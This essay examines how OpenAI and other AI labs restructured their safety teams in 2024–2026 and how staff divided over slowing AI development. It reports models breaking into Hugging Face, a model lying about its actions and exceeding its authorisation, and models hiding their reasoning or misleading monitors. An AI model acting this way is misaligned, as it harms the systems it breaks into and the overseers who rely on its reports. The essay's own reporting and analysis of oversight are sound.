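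A company can also have internal auditors who never examine the important questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 50% for internal audit because its framework mentions auditors but doesn't make clear whether they examine how well its frontier AI controls work or only whether staff follow the procedure. Microsoft scored zero on the criterion of naming people who can challenge management on risk, though it may have such people without mentioning them there. An auditor who checked only procedure would probably approve of Pelham, where the safety team always receives the model ten days before launch, as the rules require.

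## What happened when labs dissolved or merged their safety teams?

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety staff after it closed Superalignment in May 2024. By August 2026 it had closed two more teams, changed the head of a third several times and put its safety teams under a research executive. Critics mostly saw each change as another retreat from safety. But that September the company cancelled a model weeks before release because it had done badly in alignment tests, so the people who ran those tests still had some influence.

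The table shows who was in charge before and after each change. It is often unclear whom they reported to. Until August 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI had not named the executive who oversaw its preparedness work.

| Change | In charge before | In charge after | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Chief economist for the economists; various teams for the rest | None given |
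| New leadership at Preparedness, 2024–25 | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Several teams, with governance under the Safety Advisory Group | One committee for all governance |
| End of Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Various teams | Routine reorganisation |
| Merger of safety into research, July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese | Better coordination |
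| Changes at Preparedness, July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Separate leaders for each risk, who report to Jain | Deeper integration |

### AGI Readiness

Brundage's team worked on how OpenAI and the rest of society should prepare for AGI. He resigned in October 2024, after more than six years at the company, and announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the team's economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Brundage didn't say where the others would go.

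He complained mainly about what he could say in public. OpenAI had placed tighter and tighter limits on his published research, and he thought people often dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype. He wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He still encouraged people to work at the company. OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent work. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or seem to.

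Meyer suggested a more ordinary explanation, known in Silicon Valley as "getting layered". A growing company hires senior people above its early employees, who gradually lose parts of their jobs. Brundage had once worked on safety testing methods and current policy problems. By the end he had only superhuman AGI left to work on, and then he lost his economists too. Meyer was guessing that this finally made Brundage leave, since Brundage didn't mention it. If the guess is right, the closure is weaker evidence of how OpenAI's leaders saw the risk than it first seems.

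OpenAI still lost some expertise when it closed the team. A policy researcher who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities left soon after Brundage, telling colleagues that there no longer seemed to be a place for that kind of work. Brundage had urged the people who stayed to raise concerns. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* quotes his warning that OpenAI would make bad decisions "if we succumb to groupthink". His former team members would now have to raise their concerns as small minorities on other teams.

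### Mission Alignment was not Superalignment's successor

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, with Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

The Mission Alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". Superalignment had been a research team with a technical problem to solve and a claim on some of the company's chips. When Superalignment ended, John Schulman took over Jan Leike's role. OpenAI created Mission Alignment four months later.

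The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* mistakenly called Mission Alignment "Superalignment's successor", and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be. The similar names must have contributed to the mistake. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* also refers at one point to "the Alignment team", which sounds like a group of researchers trying to control AI systems.

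The team may still have been a modest check on the company. Data Phoenix writes that the team was supposed to keep OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the mission, and Achiam had spent years on safety research. OpenAI said the former members were doing similar work in their new roles, but couldn't say where. Achiam became "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI. In July 2026, he announced that he was leaving.

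The confusion affects how people count OpenAI's closures. In July 2026 The Next Web listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August it called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Combining the lists gives four teams, but Mission Alignment mostly explained the company's purpose, and OpenAI says Preparedness still exists.

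### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe, has had three heads since late 2023, none of whom held the job for a year.

The first, Aleksander Mądry, was a professor at MIT. OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it, days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety. A former senior employee told Obsolete that the move was particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person there "with a safety-focused role who was empowered at all". His successor, Candela, said on LinkedIn in spring 2025 that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. He had moved into management in 2009 and wanted to write code again. That sounds more like a personal choice than a dispute over risk.

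Preparedness work was now spread over several teams, and Sandhini Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group, whose leader changes every year. But by the end of 2025, the company was advertising for a new head of Preparedness. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and about five months later he moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

Before the changes of July 2026, OpenAI had already tried running preparedness without a single head and then gone back to having one. Frequent turnover is probably a problem under either arrangement, because it takes time to learn which test results should worry people, and more time to earn the standing to delay a launch over one.

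### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Her title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, told colleagues the same week that he was leaving. Zeff, who reported the memo for Wired, wrote that Jain would fill the job for the time being and report to Glaese.

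*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* criticises the change and points out that Glaese reports to Chen. Chen is therefore responsible both for improving the next model and for the people who may conclude that it is unsafe. Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. The arrangement somewhat resembles NASA's before the Columbia accident, when shuttle managers funded the safety staff who checked their work.

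Chen gave a practical reason for the merger. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and he wrote that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". A former employee critical of the company's safety practices had described a similar problem to Obsolete in 2025. Details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and this person could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. An independent safety team would do little to solve this problem if other employees still didn't know what it was doing.

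Glaese already led alignment, so it is also hard to describe her as an outsider placed over the safety staff. One could equally say that OpenAI gave an alignment leader a bigger job. Her background doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because she still has release dates to meet.

The merger may have led to Heidecke's exit, but OpenAI was losing senior people from all over the company. The Next Web cites a Business Insider count of 12 executives who had left by August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) links many of the changes to a planned stock market listing and quotes a source who called them a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Fidji Simo, the second most senior executive, stepped down for health reasons. OpenAI may have purged its safety staff, but the departures from other teams make that less obvious than the safety departures alone would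 suggest.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report and told reporters that it had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

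In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its first version of the story and said it now understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the restructuring as creating "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. That sounds like a bigger change than one person switching jobs, though Brockman may have meant all of the summer's changes, including the merger.

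The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. OpenAI kept the work and apparently the people, but removed the person whose only job was to lead them. Jain now has to consider how the risks the three specialists cover combine, while also running the rest of safety systems. A full-time head of Preparedness would have had more time for this, although no head had stayed long enough to gain much experience at it.

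The reports contain little about how staff felt. One source, whose team is unknown, told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". Calcalist presents the remark as a reaction to a series of departures and changes. Leike repeated his 2024 complaint that OpenAI was putting shiny products ahead of safety. He had worked there, but he left two years before this reorganisation and joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

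### Could the merged teams still say no?

After the Hugging Face breach, and before the merger had settled, some outside experts thought OpenAI's own rules might already require it to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if a model could escape, find an unknown flaw and attack another company without reaching the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Others thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of attack.

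After the breach, OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). In early August, its tests of an upcoming model, Astra, could not rule out critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. After this delay, OpenAI released Astra at the start of September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

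The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence that safety staff could stop a release. OpenAI planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, said the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. But in internal tests, researchers found that it was sometimes dishonest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

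OpenAI cancelled the model's release in late September and said it would work on the safety of later models instead. Jain said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference, which would have been a natural place to show the model.

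This is decent evidence that the merged safety staff were not isolated, since their test results reached people with the power to cancel a launch, and the launch didn't happen. It is weaker evidence on whether they were insulated from commercial pressure. Jain explained the decision in public, but that doesn't mean she could have made it against the wishes of Glaese, Chen or Altman.

Product staff had their own reasons to be wary of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that asks an AI agent to tidy its customer database doesn't want the agent to send the records to an outside service and then deny it. OpenAI also lost relatively little by dropping the model, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and could stay on sale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

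If a model instead did exactly what customers asked, stood to bring in $5 billion a year and gave a novice real help in making a biological weapon, product staff would have no complaint about its behaviour. Safety concerns alone would have to justify holding it back. OpenAI's record contains nothing quite like this. The nearest example is the first Astra, which OpenAI delayed over its possible hacking ability and then released after more safety testing.

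OpenAI also faced outside pressure. The Hugging Face breach had embarrassed the company, another of its models had accessed an Australian health database, and Altman had just joined other executives in calling for slower development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of its researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, the ability to resign gave safety staff some influence, whoever they reported to.

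OpenAI now also checks models before employees use them. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, along with monitoring of everything the model does. This check matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because a model can cause harm even when it is used only inside the company. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

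### Was OpenAI more careful when its teams were separate?

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI still had its Superalignment team and Mądry still ran Preparedness, yet Meyer reports that staff got only nine days to safety-test GPT-4o before its launch. A year later, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing times from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson called such descriptions unfair and said the company's practices were still very rigorous.

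OpenAI rushed one launch when it had several separate safety teams and cancelled another after merging them. Defenders of the merger could cite this, and it does weaken the idea that separate teams had kept OpenAI cautious. But it doesn't show that the merger made the company more careful, because much else had also changed. Between 2024 and September 2026, an OpenAI model had broken into another company for the first time. OpenAI was also approaching a stock market listing, and a second disaster could cost shareholders a great deal of money.

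Competition might have discouraged OpenAI from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Calcalist put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at $47 billion, so a delay risked letting Anthropic pull further ahead. OpenAI cancelled the model anyway, which makes the decision somewhat more impressive but doesn't show whether the reporting line had anything to do with it.

The teams' leaders changed along with the structure. AGI Readiness ended as Brundage resigned, Heidecke left as safety merged into research, and Preparedness lost its head when its work was divided. With only a handful of cases, all at one company, nobody can separate the effect of a new reporting line from the effect of a new boss. Nobody appears to have recorded staff views before and after each change, and the accounts of frustration and anxiety come from people who chose to talk to reporters.

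### How do other labs compare?

In August 2026, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic's safeguards may have been good enough, or the company may have been overconfident. Freedman noted that it is hard to verify alignment from inside a company, and outsiders have even less information.

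The division between teams may also mean something different at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads alignment work there, and safety and capabilities staff alike ultimately answer to Dario Amodei, who came from OpenAI's safety camp. He might take a warning more seriously than an executive bored by the subject would. But if most people at the company already share his view of the risks, few may be able to point out where it is wrong. The best-known public exchange between the two kinds of staff was friendly. Hubinger endorsed a capabilities researcher's account of the danger as that researcher was resigning.

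Much less is known about the other labs. The Future of Life Institute's findings leave it unclear whether safety staff at Google DeepMind could block a launch. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which probably discourages former employees from describing relations between the teams. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which has been part of Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026.

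### A deadline for safety teams and auditors

Some of these companies may soon have to be clearer about how they organize safety work. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadlines come from a voluntary accord with President Trump, signed on 29 September, the day after news broke that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

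For SpaceX, keeping this promise could mean building a safety team almost from nothing. OpenAI can cite its existing teams under Jain, so the promise may change very little there unless it also covers whom those teams report to and what they can stop. It can be hard to establish even whether a team exists, as the Financial Times and OpenAI showed in August.

Outside auditors could help by reading internal records that reporters never see, such as those showing who asked for more testing time before a launch and who refused it. However, the companies have to hire them by the end of December, and the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so for the first month the auditors may not know what to check.

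## Did the disputes of 2026 still divide staff by team?

The disputes of 2026 mostly did not divide staff by team. The most widely read resignation of the year came from a capabilities researcher, and alignment researchers at his company publicly agreed with him. Heads of capabilities research at OpenAI and Meta joined people who study how to control AI in signing a statement about pacing its development. Staff still disagreed about what their employers should do, but a person's team was often a poor guide to which side they took.

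### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. The signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

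Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that the signatories want the option to slow down in case anyone needs it, and are not calling for a slowdown now. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could therefore sign alongside someone who puts it at 60%.

The signatories near the top of the list include Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Safety leaders such as Anca Dragan of Google and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also signed. So did Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety.

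### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the website saved on GitHub, recorded 1,134 signatories on 28 July.

| Employer | Named | Anonymous | Total | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 405 | 128 | 533 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 272 | 58 | 330 | 18% |
| Google | 124 | 67 | 191 | 35% |
| Meta | 51 | 11 | 62 | 18% |
| Others | 15 | 3 | 18 | 17% |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 withheld their names. This time, 82% of OpenAI's signatories gave theirs. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both officially endorsed the statement, so employees hadn't necessarily become braver. Google's signatories were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to stay anonymous, perhaps because they were less sure how their employer would react.

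Most signatories' teams can't be identified from their job titles. Of the 867 people who gave their names, 34 have a title that mentions safety, alignment or preparedness, and 17 have one that mentions a stage of training or reinforcement learning. The other 94% or so gave a title that mentions neither, or no title, so the two-to-one ratio is weak evidence of how many signatories work on each side. Many wrote only "Member of Technical Staff", a title that OpenAI and Anthropic give to all sorts of engineers and researchers. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, gave that title and mentioned his role only in his comment.

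Headcounts are more useful. One forum post guessed that OpenAI had 15 technical safety researchers and Anthropic had 40. Even if the real numbers were five times as large and every one of those researchers signed, most of the signatories at both companies would have to be doing something else. Some work in security, policy or content moderation, which a broad definition of safety would include, but those jobs are unlikely to account for several hundred people. At least eight signatories have sales titles, such as "Account Executive" or "GTM" (go-to-market). That's a tiny number, but sales staff rarely speak publicly about the dangers of AI.

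Most employees didn't sign the statement. The number of signers at OpenAI later reached 394, about 13% of the 3,000 people who worked there in mid-2025. The others may have disagreed, been too busy, or never seen it.

The comments that seventy signatories had left by 28 July differ much more than a reader of the statement would expect. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Joshua Achiam, who spent years on safety research at OpenAI, thought the idea deserved serious consideration but hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer, who works on frontier AI at Google, warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed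 because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

Of these four, Clyde would rank near the top in wanting a slowdown and Achiam near the bottom, the reverse of what their careers would suggest. But only 6% of the signatories commented, and people with unusual views may be more inclined to explain themselves.

### A capabilities researcher resigns

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry. The thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

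Coxon criticised his two employers for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. He contrasted the two companies and did not suggest that only safety staff understood the stakes. If he is right, comparing safety staff from every lab with all other staff may miss the larger difference between companies.

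As Stanciuc explains, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to build such systems. He didn't call either company's safety work fake.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

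Their colleagues seem to have reacted in a similar way. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on Anthropic's internal chat, where one employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described private dinners and encrypted chats where staff organised to raise awareness of the risks. Some were urging their executives to pause development. A few approving messages can't show what a whole company thinks, though, and employees who found Coxon's posts hysterical might have kept quiet.

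Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That goes a bit too far, because people can agree about the size of a danger and still disagree about facts that determine what to do about it.

Suppose an executive and a researcher at the same lab both put the chance of extinction at 12%. The executive stays because he thinks the chance would rise to 15% if their lab dropped out and a more careless company took the lead. The researcher resigns because she thinks their lab pushes its rivals to move faster, and that the chance would fall to 10% without it. A survey of only their risk estimates would not show this disagreement.

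Alarm had spread well beyond the safety teams. Both groups had watched the same models break out of the same tests, and in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source says that the Hugging Face incident started a broader shift in thinking inside the labs about how to scale safely. It would be reasonable to conclude that the old divide has closed, but the people who spoke up were mostly those who agreed with Coxon, so the evidence doesn't show how many of their colleagues shared the alarm.

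### From talking about a slowdown to slowing down

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for slower AI development. According to *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, by Reuters reporters Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar calls.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

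At Meta, the July signatories included the chief scientist, a vice president of AI research and the director of alignment and risk. Leaders from both kinds of team had therefore signed a statement that is in some tension with their boss's position, though they did not necessarily disagree with him outright. The vice president, Dawn Song, wrote that deliberate pacing is "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need, but that governments should prepare for it. Someone could hold that view and still oppose slowing down in September.

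Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason to object, since Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that is behind has the most to lose if everyone slows down. People are suspicious of the leaders' commercial motives too, because a slowdown could protect their advantage and strict rules might be too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Chinese state media accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly on advanced technology, while President Trump said that a slowdown would benefit only China.

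Some of the July signatories had similar worries. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulations to their own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI.

Amodei and Altman could have been sincere even if they had something to gain. Their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that could exceed $1 trillion, and warning investors that the product might get out of control seems unlikely to raise the share price unless they take it as proof of how powerful the product is. A better test of sincerity is to look at what a proposed slowdown would restrict. Suspicion of their motives would look justified if it mainly limited companies that are trying to catch up, but less so if it also stopped the leading companies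 from training their next models, because they would be giving up something valuable.

In September the Financial Times reported a rift over how to put talk of a slowdown into practice. Events at OpenAI that month show why staff might have argued about it. Launching Astra at a press conference on 3 September, the company admitted that it was finding its systems harder to control and monitor. On 6 September, Pachocki publicly backed voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for the whole industry. Two days later, Nolan reports, OpenAI told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

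A consistent defence of this is that stopping alone might have handed the lead to OpenAI's rivals. But any lab can say the same until they all agree to stop, so an employee who wanted a slowdown that autumn could not tell whether a company was waiting for its rivals or had no intention of stopping.

### The firings at OpenAI

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all members of its safety staff. All three had signed the July statement, as had Pachocki, Chen and Coxon. The signatories included people on opposite sides of the autumn's disputes, so having signed was a poor guide to who would side with whom.

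OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In a fuller public statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

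The company also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not link the firings to the Hugging Face investigation or to METR, which it had asked to audit the incident, and it did not say which documents or conversations it meant. Its account is therefore hard to check, but employers often have legal reasons to withhold such details, and describing secret information could expose it further.

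Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in an open letter of 8 October to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate explanation for each of them.

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says that this work required close communication with outsiders and that he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood. In a separate post on X, which Forlini quotes, he wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
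- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and IT failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

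All three denied leaking material for an article in The Information about models that are harder to monitor. Balesni wrote in his own post on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three said the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning monitorable, and to write clear rules for working with outside groups.

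The researchers' account contains many more details that someone could check, such as the date of an IT request. Board members could also confirm whether they knew about Balesni's work. But the researchers chose what to include and could answer only the accusations they had heard.

The most important conflict is over the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the letter says people were still developing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. An outside reviewer could settle much of this by reading the rules as they stood on the day of each alleged violation. Both sides may also be partly right. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to reduce a danger. Enforcing that rule can frighten others who talk to outsiders, even if the company has ordinary reasons for doing so.

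This dispute is hard to describe as safety against capabilities. Korbak, a safety researcher, said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. By their account, the researchers also worked with board members, senior executives and the outside auditor. If that account is right, they had unusually good access but very little protection.

### Researchers against executives?

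Another reading is that the main division is now between researchers of every kind and the executives they work for. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge their companies' leaders and shape policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they also helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. The company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

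A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. OpenAI said what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. Executives had other reasons to change course, since the public was turning against AI and some regulation had come to look inevitable.

Curi attributes the researchers' power mainly to scarcity. Labs compete so hard for the best researchers that some pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and executives will listen carefully to someone every rival wants to hire. The three people OpenAI fired evidently didn't have that protection. If influence depends on how hard someone is to replace, a lab's most effective critic may be a famous capabilities researcher, while little-known safety researchers may be among the easiest staff to remove.

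Still, "executives" is a poor name for one side of this dispute, since Amodei, Pachocki and Chen signed the July statement. Marks also thinks that concern rises with seniority, which goes against the story of worried researchers and complacent bosses, though this is only his impression and he was talking about AI developers in general. The two sides may differ in what they have to answer for. A chief executive who stops a training run has to explain it to shareholders, customers and staff who own shares, while a researcher who asks for the same thing doesn't. The researcher might also find it difficult to stop the run if she were chief executive.

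### Do they mean the same thing by "pacing"?

The old divide might also persist even where both sides use the same words. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, Wang coined the term "pacing" in the sense that the July statement made popular. The term was very successful. "Decel" is an insult and supporting a "pause" means supporting a stop, but a person can favour pacing and still want to go quite fast.

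The signatories' comments suggest that many of them wanted different things. Grace Atwood, who works at Anthropic, wrote that slowing down does not mean slower research and development, and that the industry should direct more of its capabilities towards safety research. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported pacing but wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Neither wants the indefinite ban that Carroll raises as a possibility.

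The companies' behaviour gives this reading some support. In June, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* described the same pattern of warnings followed by launches and plans to sell shares. If using words like "catastrophic" and "pacing" no longer carries any consequences for the speaker, everyone can use them and little will change.

However, even if a shared vocabulary hides disagreement, that disagreement may not follow team lines. Clyde and Carroll work on opposite sides of the supposed divide, and both take a slowdown seriously. Atwood's and Moore's views are closer to each other than to Clyde's or Carroll's, and Atwood's title doesn't identify her team. To show that staff still divide by team, someone would have to find that safety staff as a group want measures that require much greater sacrifices than those capabilities staff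 want. Too few commenters gave a title that identifies their team for the comments to show this.

### The argument over unreleased models

By November, staff were arguing about whether their companies should release their best models at all. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

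Mills writes that some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the company rather than release them to the public. Several employees thought their executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. People who knew what releasing the models could mean feared that executives would put profits first.

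OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

This is probably the best evidence that the dispute now sets employees against executives. It is weaker evidence that the teams agree, because Mills doesn't say how many sources came from safety, capabilities or product teams. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and frightened employees have more reason to call a reporter than those who think the work is going well.

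The proposals would also affect the teams differently. If a lab stopped training new models, capabilities staff would lose most of their work, while product staff could keep selling the existing ones. If it kept training models but stopped releasing them, product staff would have nothing new to sell, but capabilities staff would still have interesting new models to work on. Safety staff might dislike training without release almost as much as a risky launch. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said, and the Hugging Face breach is a good example.

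Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had raised a related objection in his comment on the July statement. He thought rules covering only public models could push the most advanced abilities into private systems, which only a few people can use and outsiders can't examine. A company that kept its best model to itself could still use it to design the next one, so its lead might grow while it appeared to be holding back. A capabilities researcher could accept that arrangement much more easily than a safety or product colleague, even if all three feared the model equally.
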